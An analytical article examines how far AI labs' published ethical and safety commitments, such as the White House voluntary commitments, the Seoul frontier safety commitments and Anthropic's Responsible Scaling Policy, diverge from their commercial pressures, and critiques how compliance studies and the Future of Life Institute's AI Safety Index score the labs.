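# The gap between AI labs' ethical commitments and their commercial and technical priorities, and how it is measured

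## What AI labs promise and what pulls against the promises

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2018 they have published many stated commitments, which are public promises about how they will limit the harm their systems might do. These range from general principles to specific rules. The labs also sell access to their models, raise money from investors and try to release each new model before their rivals do. Critics have long suspected that the labs put these commercial goals ahead of their promises whenever the two conflict. Checking this takes some care because the promises differ greatly in what they require and in who could enforce them.

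### The promises, in the order they appeared

In June 2018 Google published seven objectives for its AI work, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, and named four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google called these "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", but some of the wording is loose. The weapons ban covers only technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people. Google also ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm, but where the risk of harm was material, it would still proceed if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

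In its Charter, published the same year, OpenAI worried that the final stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work) would become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

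Voluntary commitments, which a lab makes to a government or at a summit with no legal penalty for breaking them, followed in 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight, ranging from red-teaming (having testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour) to watermarks on AI-generated images and sound. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple a year later (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). A scope clause near the top of the July text limited any commitment that mentioned particular models to those more powerful than everything then on the market, including GPT-4. A signatory could therefore release a weaker model without external testing and still keep its commitments. For the September signatories, the White House changed the point of comparison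 to each company's own most advanced model.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made more demanding commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold, according to AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

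A safety framework is a document in which a lab states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) describes its logic as "if-then". If a model crosses a certain capability level, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company must put stricter safeguards in place against misuse and theft of the model. The policy also included a pause pledge, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the lab cannot contain the risks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

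A footnote in earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a competitor clause, which lets a lab relax a commitment if rivals release comparable systems without similar safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pause pledge in February 2026, while its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### What pulls the other way

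Money is the easiest pressure to see. Anthropic's IPO filing shows revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and commitments to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within twelve months (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*). Four quarters at the third-quarter rate would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the spending due in those twelve months. The plan works only if revenue keeps growing quickly, but *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss. Holding back a finished model for another month of tests is expensive for a lab in that position.

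OpenAI's figures are of the same order. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, found that the company told investors in February 2026 to expect a computing bill of around $600 billion, and that its presentation put the figure at $856 billion by July. News of a memo by Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, followed in December. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure before a stock-market listing planned for 2027. Discounting means that a dollar this year counts for more than a dollar next year. Taken literally, the measure penalises any delay, so a safety test that postpones a launch registers as a loss even if every customer waits.

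Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, explains the spending differently in *Our principles*. He concedes that buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue looks weird, and attributes it to a belief in universal prosperity, which requires cheap AI for everybody. He may well mean it, but OpenAI still has to pay for the computing power with money from sales or investors.

Labs also face pressure from investors. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) said the company had capped shareholders' returns so that it would have no incentive to pursue unlimited profit and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. Computing power is limited too. Labs use the same chips to run safety tests, train the next model and serve paying customers, so time spent on one is unavailable for the others.

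Competition can also pull labs away from their promises. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, one of its executives said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which every lab might prefer that all of them go slower, but each loses by going slower alone. Formal models of racing specify when that reasoning holds. A company that simply wanted to go fast would give the same explanation, so the executive's statement alone is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive.

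The influence of government customers is less predictable. Google wrote its 2018 principles after months of controversy over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the contract in April and dozens resigned the next month. In the principles, Google renounced weapons but said it would continue working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue.

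Some promises face hardly any of this pressure. The third White House commitment is to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The White House text describes these weights as core intellectual property, so a lab would guard them anyway. Evidence that a lab protects its weights is good news for security, but it shows almost nothing about whether the promise changed the lab's behaviour.

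### Ethics and safety

"Ethics" has a narrow sense in this field, covering fairness, rights, labour and privacy. "Safety" usually means preventing misuse, loss of control over AI systems, and catastrophe. The two concerns developed somewhat separately. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how, in Britain between 2016 and 2019, the young AI safety movement worried about severe harm from future systems while legislators dealt with bias and data protection. In 2018, a House of Lords committee concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

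The promises reflect that history unevenly. Google's principles are mostly about ethics in the narrow sense, and safety is one of their seven objectives. The Seoul commitments concentrate on severe risks. The White House list covers both ethics and safety, sometimes in a single commitment. Its red-teaming commitment, for example, covers biological weapons, whether a model can copy itself, and bias and discrimination. The measurements described below include both kinds of promise.

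The distinction affects measurement, most obviously when researchers count words. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles that OpenAI posted on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Some form of the word "ethics" appeared in 16 of them. In 2024 alone, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times and "ethics" seven times. A researcher could therefore conclude that OpenAI barely discussed its responsibilities or that it discussed little else, depending on which word they counted. The words also overlap in subject, since the White House text puts testing for bias under the heading "Safety".

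A single overall grade also hides differences within a lab, which can take great care over bioweapons and very little over the people who label its training data. The available evidence also varies by type of harm. An outsider can test a released product today for unfair treatment of its users. But no AI catastrophe of the kind the frameworks describe has occurred, so a safety grade mostly measures preparation, meaning the tests a lab has run, the thresholds it has set and the safeguards it has installed.

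### Three gaps that go by one name

People who complain about a gap between principles and practice may be making any of three comparisons.

People who compare AI labs' promises may be comparing vague words with usable rules, and nobody can show that a lab broke a promise without knowing how to apply it. Wang and colleagues found that the White House commitments gave no clear criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score anyone. One indicator is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, which is narrower than the original commitment, though reasonable people could still disagree about what "empowers" means.

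People who describe a gap may be comparing a lab's rule with its conduct, which is the principle-practice gap in the strict sense. Kept promises need as much scrutiny here as broken ones. Anthropic's framework called for stricter safeguards on models that might help with chemical or biological weapons, and the company kept that promise by switching them on in May 2025. It also reports that it could do so at reasonable cost, so the episode is better evidence that the safeguards were feasible than that the company would keep them in place under pressure. Outsiders often cannot see a lab's conduct. The companies that signed the White House commitments promised public reporting in only one of the eight, so someone who finds no evidence on the others cannot tell whether a company broke its promise or kept it without saying so.

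A reported gap may also be between an earlier promise and its later version. The principles that Altman published in April 2026 omit the OpenAI Charter's commitment to stop competing with a rival and assist it. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI was no longer willing to step aside. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the clause intact, so it is unclear which document governs.

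Keeping these comparisons separate matters because a lab can narrow one gap by widening another. It can comply perfectly with a rule by wording it loosely, or by rewriting it shortly before it would constrain the lab. Critics can find breaches most easily when a lab writes exact rules and leaves them unchanged. Measuring conduct only against current rules therefore tends to rank vague labs above candid ones. Williams and Freund partly defend Anthropic's revision for its candour, saying they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it will not follow. That preference is reasonable, but the new text permits things the old one ruled out, and checking compliance with the new text alone would not detect that.

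### Ethics washing, and the case against bare principles

Ethics washing means using ethical language for the sake of reputation while making decisions on other grounds. Wilfley and colleagues describe the typical result as a company that publishes values pages and principles documents but bases its decisions on product roadmaps and release cycles. Ethics washing is harder to prove than a gap between promises and conduct, because it concerns motives. A lab can make a promise sincerely and then fail to keep it, or change its mind for reasons it believes. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they identified significant ethics washing at OpenAI, but they studied its vocabulary, not its decisions. One of their suggestions for further research is to check how such statements correspond with technical practice.

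The best-known argument that principles will not bind anyone does not depend on motives. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) noted that at least 84 initiatives had published AI principles, and that these had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Those principles have had real influence in medicine, which Mittelstadt attributed to four things that AI development lacks.

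- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put that person's interests first. Developers in companies owe theirs chiefly to shareholders. (OpenAI's Charter declares a primary fiduciary duty to humanity, without naming anyone who could enforce it.)
- Medicine has a long professional history with detailed norms, some of them written after atrocities. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings.
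- Ethics committees, licensing boards and a stock of precedents turn medical principles into daily practice. AI development has no comparably tested method, and "fairness" means different things to people who all sincerely endorse it.
- A doctor can lose the licence to practise. A software engineer whom a professional body expels can generally carry on working.

Mittelstadt also cited evidence on codes of conduct. One study found that the code of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of many occupations found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. On this view, a developer that signs a code without enforceable obligations sacrifices nothing,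 improves its reputation at once, and gives policymakers a reason to delay regulation.

Mittelstadt's argument fits Google's 2018 principles better than the later safety frameworks, which have triggers, named procedures and an officer responsible for compliance. Anthropic says its framework changed behaviour inside the company by making safeguards a requirement for launching a model, and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. This is the company's own account, though the safeguards it built are real. Anthropic also points out that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require the most advanced developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. This supports Mittelstadt's argument more than it refutes it, since the promise to have a framework gained force once laws required one. Those laws do not cover promises about fairness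 or labour.

Whether unenforced promises change conduct is an empirical question. Researchers can start with the written promise by scoring conduct against it, grading whole companies, and comparing its successive versions. They can also examine decisions in which keeping a promise costs money, count what labs publish and what conferences and summits discuss, and question people inside the labs. The hardest task is working out how much of any gap is due to commercial pressure.

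## Turning a promise into a checklist and scoring it

The most direct way to test a promise is to break it into narrow questions, called indicators, look for evidence on each one, and count how many a company passes. The fullest example for AI companies is Wang and colleagues' August 2025 study of the White House commitments. They released all their scores with reasons, so readers can check each step from the wording of a promise to the final percentage and disagree with any of them.

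### The procedure

1. Choose the promise. The White House text was convenient because sixteen companies had signed it in nearly the same form, so one checklist would do for all of them.
2. Split it into indicators. Wang and colleagues cut the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They kept to the original wording so as not to invent a stricter promise than the companies had made. Bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) got two indicators, and public reporting got seven.
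3. Decide what counts as evidence. They accepted only what a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.
4. Search. They read each company's main documents, such as policies, research papers and model cards (fact sheets that accompany a model). Then they sent a scripted question about every company and indicator to Perplexity, an AI search engine, and reviewed the pages it returned.
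5. Score. Two of the authors separately gave a 1 or a 0 to each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, with a source and a quotation.
6. Resolve disagreements. The two scorers agreed on 363 pairs. The whole team discussed the other 117 and settled on a score for each.
7. Add up. A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators that it passed.

Scoring each indicator as a one or a zero still requires judgement. The scorers agreed 75.6% of the time, which the team calls substantial agreement, but because companies passed about half of all indicators, chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time. The team attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the commitments. It also refined the criteria during scoring, as disagreements came up. That was probably unavoidable with such loose wording, but it means that what the scorers found in companies' documents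 could have influenced the standard those companies had to meet.

### One commitment, four indicators

The seventh White House commitment is about research on the risks AI poses to society. Wang and colleagues turned its main sentence, a list of general promises, into four indicators.

| Indicator | What earned the point |
|---|---|
| Empowers its trust and safety team | The company names such a team and gives it the resources or authority to deal with risks |
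| Advances AI safety research | The company produces safety research or builds tools for it |
| Advances privacy | The company reduces privacy risks from users' prompts or stored data |
| Protects children | The company works with groups such as Thorn against child sexual abuse material; paying for outside research is not enough |

Google got all four points, OpenAI three and Anthropic two. Only Google and Inflection got the point for trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product. OpenAI missed it because the scorers found no relevant mention of such a team, though the company had announced a Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic missed that point too, and also the one for privacy, where the scorers found no relevant evidence.

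The questions are much easier to score than the original promise, but they leave part of it out. The commitment's title mentions research on avoiding bias and discrimination, and none of the four indicators covers such research directly, so a company could stop all its work on bias and still get full marks on this commitment.

Some indicators are also stricter than others. A partnership with a child protection group was enough to earn the point on children, but no company passed the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, which is part of the eighth commitment. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. The scorers gave OpenAI no point for it because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations or impact. Both decisions are defensible on the wording, but a percentage that combines them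 gives the lenient indicator and the strict one equal weight.

### The scores

On average, companies passed 53% of the indicators according to the paper's abstract, and 52.3% according to its detailed results. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 (83.3%), and Apple came last with 4 (13.3%). Apple signed in July 2024, five months before the cut-off date, while every other company had at least fifteen months.

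Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and Wang and colleagues gave eleven companies zero. Bug bounties had the second-lowest average, at 34%. Companies scored highest on watermarks and other ways of marking AI-generated images and sound, at 92%.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. They averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 39.0%. The data cannot show that membership makes companies keep their promises. The six members were also among the seven companies that signed first, so membership and early signing overlap almost completely. (The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%.) The members are also mostly the largest companies, with the most staff to write the documents that earn points. Part of the gap also comes from the checklist itself,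 because one indicator, for a forum that shares information on risks, went mostly to companies that belonged to this one. That indicator accounts for only 3.3 points of the 35-point gap, but it illustrates why it is worth checking whether a supposed cause of high scores is also an item on the checklist.

### Weights, and what one point is worth

The headline score weights every indicator equally, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, makes up 23% of a company's score, and bug bounties, which have two, make up 7%. Reporting counts for more because the White House text lists more things to report. Nothing in the text implies that reporting matters more than three times as much as bug bounties.

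The alternative is to calculate a percentage for each commitment and then average the eight percentages. Wang and colleagues also give those figures in the bottom row of their table of commitments.

| | Indicators weighted equally | Commitments weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 85% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 77% |
| Google | 76.7% | 72% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 74% |
| Apple | 13.3% | 11% |
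| Average of all sixteen | 52.3% | 48% |

The figures in the first column are sums of the scores in the paper's table. The paper's text gives higher numbers for Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Changing the weights hardly affects the top and bottom of the ranking, but it swaps Google and Microsoft. A gap of three or four points between two companies doesn't mean much.

A single undisclosed practice can change a company's score by three or four points. OpenAI scored zero on whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak a model. The scorers recorded no evidence of one, though they cited a 2024 article about OpenAI hiring someone to investigate its own employees, because their rule did not allow a press report to earn the point. If OpenAI did have such a programme, counting it would raise the company's score from 83.3% to 86.7%, or from 85% to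 89% with the commitments weighted equally. If all eleven companies that scored zero on model weights had all three of the listed security practices but had not disclosed them, counting those practices would add ten points to each company's score and raise the industry average from 52.3% to about 59%.

One of those eleven zeros looks like a mistake. In the detailed scores, Palantir receives all three points for model weights by default because, as far as the scorers know, it does not develop frontier models, but the summary table lists it at 0%. Using the detailed score raises Palantir's total from 36.7% to 46.7% and the average for model weights from 17% to 23%, and leaves ten companies at zero. Anyone can find and correct this because the team published its reasons, which is a good argument for publishing them. But more than a quarter of the corrected average for the study's weakest commitment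 would then come from a company to which the commitment hardly applies.

### What a zero and a one can hide

A zero means that the search did not find enough public evidence. The company may not have acted, may not have published its work, or may have published it on a page that was hard to find. Wang and colleagues point out that companies often remove old documents or bury them several layers deep on their websites.

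The low score for securing model weights seems the most likely to reflect companies' silence rather than poor security. Companies would guard their weights even without a promise, yet this commitment has the lowest score. It would be odd if they were most negligent where negligence would hurt them most. A description of security measures can also help an attacker, so a careful company might publish little. The paper accepts that complete openness could weaken security, but argues that the other companies could probably disclose more without harm, since at least one had disclosed enough to pass each of the three indicators. That is a fair criticism of the companies' openness, but it gives little reason to think their security is poor.

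They similarly defend relying on public evidence, on the grounds that the companies made these promises publicly and say they support transparency, and that a company can raise its score by publishing more. The study therefore measures demonstrated compliance, and its percentages are best read as a minimum for what companies did on the checklist items.

The scores are not quite a minimum either, because a company can earn points on indicators that don't apply to it. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically received all four watermarking points. Anthropic was one of them, and without those four indicators its score would fall from 24 of 30 (80%) to 20 of 26 (77%). The average watermarking score was still 83.9% among companies that do make such models, so this rule doesn't account for the high average. A "does not apply" option would have avoided the problem.

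Vague wording makes other points easy to earn. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when the same company did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child protection groups, although the end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child exploitation. Encryption also protects privacy, another of the four indicators, so it could count for one part of the seventh commitment and against another. Wang and colleagues doubt that commitments this broad mean much.

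Bug bounties have the same weakness. A year after the first companies signed, the AI news publication Transformer interviewed Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks labs' safety work, for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. He thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, though often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bounty programmes that excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. He said that even a bounty with many such exclusions arguably complied, because the White House had worded the promise so loosely. He also criticised OpenAI for excluding problems with its models altogether. By the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with expanding its programme to cover them. Either OpenAI changed its rules in between, or Stein-Perlman and Wang's team read them differently.

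In the same article, Meta responded to a complaint that it did not test whether its models could copy themselves, a capability the White House text explicitly mentions. A spokesperson confirmed to Transformer that Meta did not test for this specifically, but said it did test for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor. Someone scoring this with a yes-or-no indicator has to decide whether a related test is close enough to count, and reasonable people could disagree.

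The most serious weakness is the lack of a baseline. Even a perfect score would not show that a company had changed anything because of its promise. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which any company with a product to sell would do anyway. The automated search went back to the beginning of 2023, months before the first companies signed, and some of the evidence is much older. Salesforce signed in September 2023 and got the point for protecting children for its role in a task force, but the scorers cited an announcement from 2019 as evidence. That work may deserve praise, but it cannot have been a response to the White House.

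A researcher could help estimate the promise's effect by scoring each company as it stood just before it signed, and by scoring some developers that never signed. Wang and colleagues did neither, so their percentages measure how well the public record matches the text of the promise, not its effect.

### What the authors recommend

Most of these problems begin with how the White House wrote the commitments, so Wang and colleagues focus their advice on how to write future ones. They want each commitment to include a specific goal and the evidence that would prove a company had met it. They also want commitments to fit a company's role, since it makes little sense to ask a company that builds few models of its own for elaborate protection of model weights. The White House did some of this in its 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, where Meta and Microsoft took on different duties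 to match their platforms.

They also recommend that companies regularly publish reports on what they did about each commitment. A report six months after signing could state what had changed because of the promise, which would at least give researchers the company's own account of its baseline to check.

Several companies have published accounts of their own compliance, and the scorers disagreed with some of them. Meta counted the public release of information about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments, but the scorers had already given it points for public reporting and wanted evidence of something further. Salesforce counted a bug bounty whose published description did not clearly cover its AI systems. Anthropic published a web page that lists its commitments and the actions it says correspond to each. This format would save future scorers a lot of searching,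 and the scorers praised it without endorsing every claim on the page.

### The same method on the Seoul commitments

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit is far easier to score, because it can be checked from public documents and had a deadline of 10 February 2025. A lab that had published no framework by then had not kept the promise.

By May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, three of the sixteen original signatories had published a safety framework, which gives a baseline for scoring the promise. The three were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google signed on DeepMind's behalf). The other thirteen had not. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counts four companies with a published framework by September 2024, including these three, but leaves out Naver, which published one in the middle of that year.

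METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped to popularise safety frameworks, keeps a list of those that companies have published. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from ten of the original sixteen signatories, counting a draft from xAI. Seven of the thirteen companies that had lacked a framework at the time of the Seoul summit therefore had one. By March, four more companies had joined the commitments, and two of them, Magic and Nvidia, had also published frameworks, bringing the total to twelve of twenty.

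The timing is decent evidence that the promise had an effect. Companies could have written these documents at any time, but Naver published its framework within months of making the promise, and the other six published theirs around the deadline. The count stayed at twelve after the deadline. The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists the same twelve companies, and Williams and Freund also counted twelve after Anthropic's February 2026 revision. The remaining eight signatories include all three Chinese ones, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. Mistral, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing that METR counted.

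IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. IBM summarised its existing practices for governing AI, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted neither document as a framework for severe risks. Including both would bring the total to fourteen of twenty.

A stricter count would be far lower, because the signatories also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to halt if they could not stay below them. Combining METR's lists of the frameworks that contain these elements gives the following results for 2025.

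| Test | Signatories that pass, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Published a framework, or the IBM or Samsung document | 14 (70%) |
| Published a framework that METR counts | 12 (60%) |
| Framework also sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 (45%) |
| Framework also has conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 (30%) |

The six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Anthropic has since dropped its pause pledge, so a new count might find five. Each row in the table uses a reasonable reading of "kept the Seoul commitment", so a critic and a company spokesperson could each choose a true number that suited them. Anyone who quotes a compliance rate for Seoul should also say which test produced it.

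The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, also graded the original sixteen signatories soon after the deadline and found that ten had failed to fulfil at least one component of the commitment. The other six passed. This result matches METR's lists partly by coincidence, since the Midas Project named Meta among the ten. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. Its main complaint about the published frameworks was their vague thresholds.

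*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each of the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, a central part of what they had all promised in Seoul. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, so an outsider could not predict what the company would do or check afterwards whether it had kept its promise.

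These percentages can't be compared with the much higher ones for the White House commitments, because Wang and colleagues took their indicators from the commitments themselves, while Stelling and colleagues took theirs from the practice of older industries. A company can therefore score 18% on the second measure without having broken any promise. Stelling and colleagues add that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also find that a company that matched the best existing practice among its rivals on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so standards that nobody in the industry could meet cannot fully explain the low scores.

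The wording of a framework matters more now that laws refer to it. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A company with vague rules has less to fear from such a law than one with exact rules. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still described the frameworks as having "weak teeth".

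All of these reviews assess what companies have written. Whether companies follow their frameworks is harder to check from outside. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, tried to find out by asking them. Its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists Anthropic and xAI as having substantially implemented their frameworks, based on their own survey answers. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it lists the extent of implementation as "not clear". Asking companies reduces the problem of missing disclosure, but a company that describes itself favourably will look better than one that gives no account.

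## Grading whole companies, from public evidence and from inside

A checklist covers one promise at a time, but much of what people want to know about a lab lies outside any single promise. The evidence is also mixed, and can include a benchmark result, a lawsuit over a suicide, a whistleblowing policy and an interview with a chief executive. One method is to give all the evidence to experts and ask them to grade the company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, does this for nine companies.

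### From evidence to a grade

The institute's staff chose 37 indicators and sorted them into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Each indicator is a heading, such as "bug bounties" or "military use of AI", under which the staff collected facts about every company, whereas Wang and colleagues' indicators are yes-or-no questions. The staff searched company documents, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June 2026. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey on matters that labs rarely disclose, such as whistleblower protection. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied.

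Seven outside experts then read the evidence. Each gave every company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise, judging the companies against an absolute standard rather than against one another. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get the overall score. The table compares the July 2026 scores with those from the July 2025 edition and from the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

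| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
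| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | F |

The top three companies' scores have barely changed since the winter. OpenAI lost only 0.03 points, but that took it below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so its grade dropped to a C. Meta's rise and xAI's fall were much larger.

Whether the industry got worse depends on which companies and editions one compares. Among the eight companies in both of the last two editions, the average fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Including Mistral, a low-scoring newcomer, lowers the latest average to 1.27, so its addition would account for about two-fifths of the apparent fall. The seven companies in all three editions averaged 1.40, then 1.64, then 1.47, so their latest average is slightly above their average in the first of the three, a year earlier.

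DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then more than halved within that year. A change in how the panel read thin evidence seems a more likely cause than equally large swings in the company's practices. In the latest edition, some reviewers found little to evaluate in DeepSeek's governance and treated that as a gap, while others gave the company some credit because nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

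### What the grades say about promises

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework shows the risk of using the index to measure whether companies keep their promises. The company dropped its pause pledge between the last two editions, and one reviewer wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet the panel raised Anthropic's safety framework grade to B-, from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Reviewers praised the framework's detailed definitions, risk tiers and provisions for outside review. The higher grade may be fair, since a document can improve in all those respects while its central promise gets weaker, but it does not mean that Anthropic became more reliable.

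Companies get credit on some indicators for making promises, such as signing the Seoul commitments and the European Union's code of practice. The four companies with no safety framework scored slightly higher in that domain for signing such documents. Other indicators are whether a company filled in the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company could reject that policy and still keep every promise it has made.

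The risk assessment domain comes closer to measuring what companies do, because the institute limits it to tests they have carried out. Reviewers found that no company had tested its flagship model in human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on whether a model makes people better at causing harm. OpenAI disclosed that its model had been in broad use inside the company for a period before outsiders finished testing it.

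The institute also concluded that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and that this makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Most of the supporting examples are about politics. Reviewers contrasted the public warnings of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, with Google's record of being "largely uncooperative on policy". They noted that OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 and changed its position on Illinois legislation within a month. At xAI, Elon Musk personally supported an earlier California safety bill, but the company said almost nothing about most policy questions.

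These are real inconsistencies, and a checklist built from a written promise would miss them. But the finding isn't scored separately, since none of the 37 indicators directly compares a statement with an action. Opposing a bill also doesn't break a promise unless the company had promised to support that kind of law, and a company may believe a particular bill is badly written. Google's inconsistency is partly a difference between the head of one division and the parent company's policy staff. Musk controls xAI, so that explanation doesn't apply to him.

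### How much weight the scores can bear

The institute let reviewers decide how much each indicator mattered within each domain, so one expert could grade current harms mostly on benchmark results and another mostly on wrongful-death lawsuits. This lets an expert give one serious failure more weight than several good policies, but it also means that two companies with similar records could get different grades, with no written rule to explain why. The domains have equal weight, so the four indicators on existential safety count for as much as the ten on information sharing.

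The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside it can calculate how often the index's reviewers agreed, as Wang and colleagues did for their scorers (75.6% of the time). A C could mean that everyone on the panel gave a C or that half gave an A and half an F. One reviewer's grade in a single domain can be enough to change a company's overall grade. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. If one of seven reviewers had raised its grade in one domain by a full letter, its overall score would have risen by about 0.024. If only four had graded that domain, the rise would have been 0.042.

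The method also changed between editions, though less than the list of companies did. The institute kept all 35 indicators from the winter and added two on current harms, covering major safety incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. Anthropic's grade for current harms rose from C+ to B-, and OpenAI's from C- to C, although the additions might have been expected to hurt labs with military contracts and reviewers did criticise Anthropic's "questionable military engagements". Without the reviewers' individual weights, nobody can tell whether the grades would have risen further on the old indicators.

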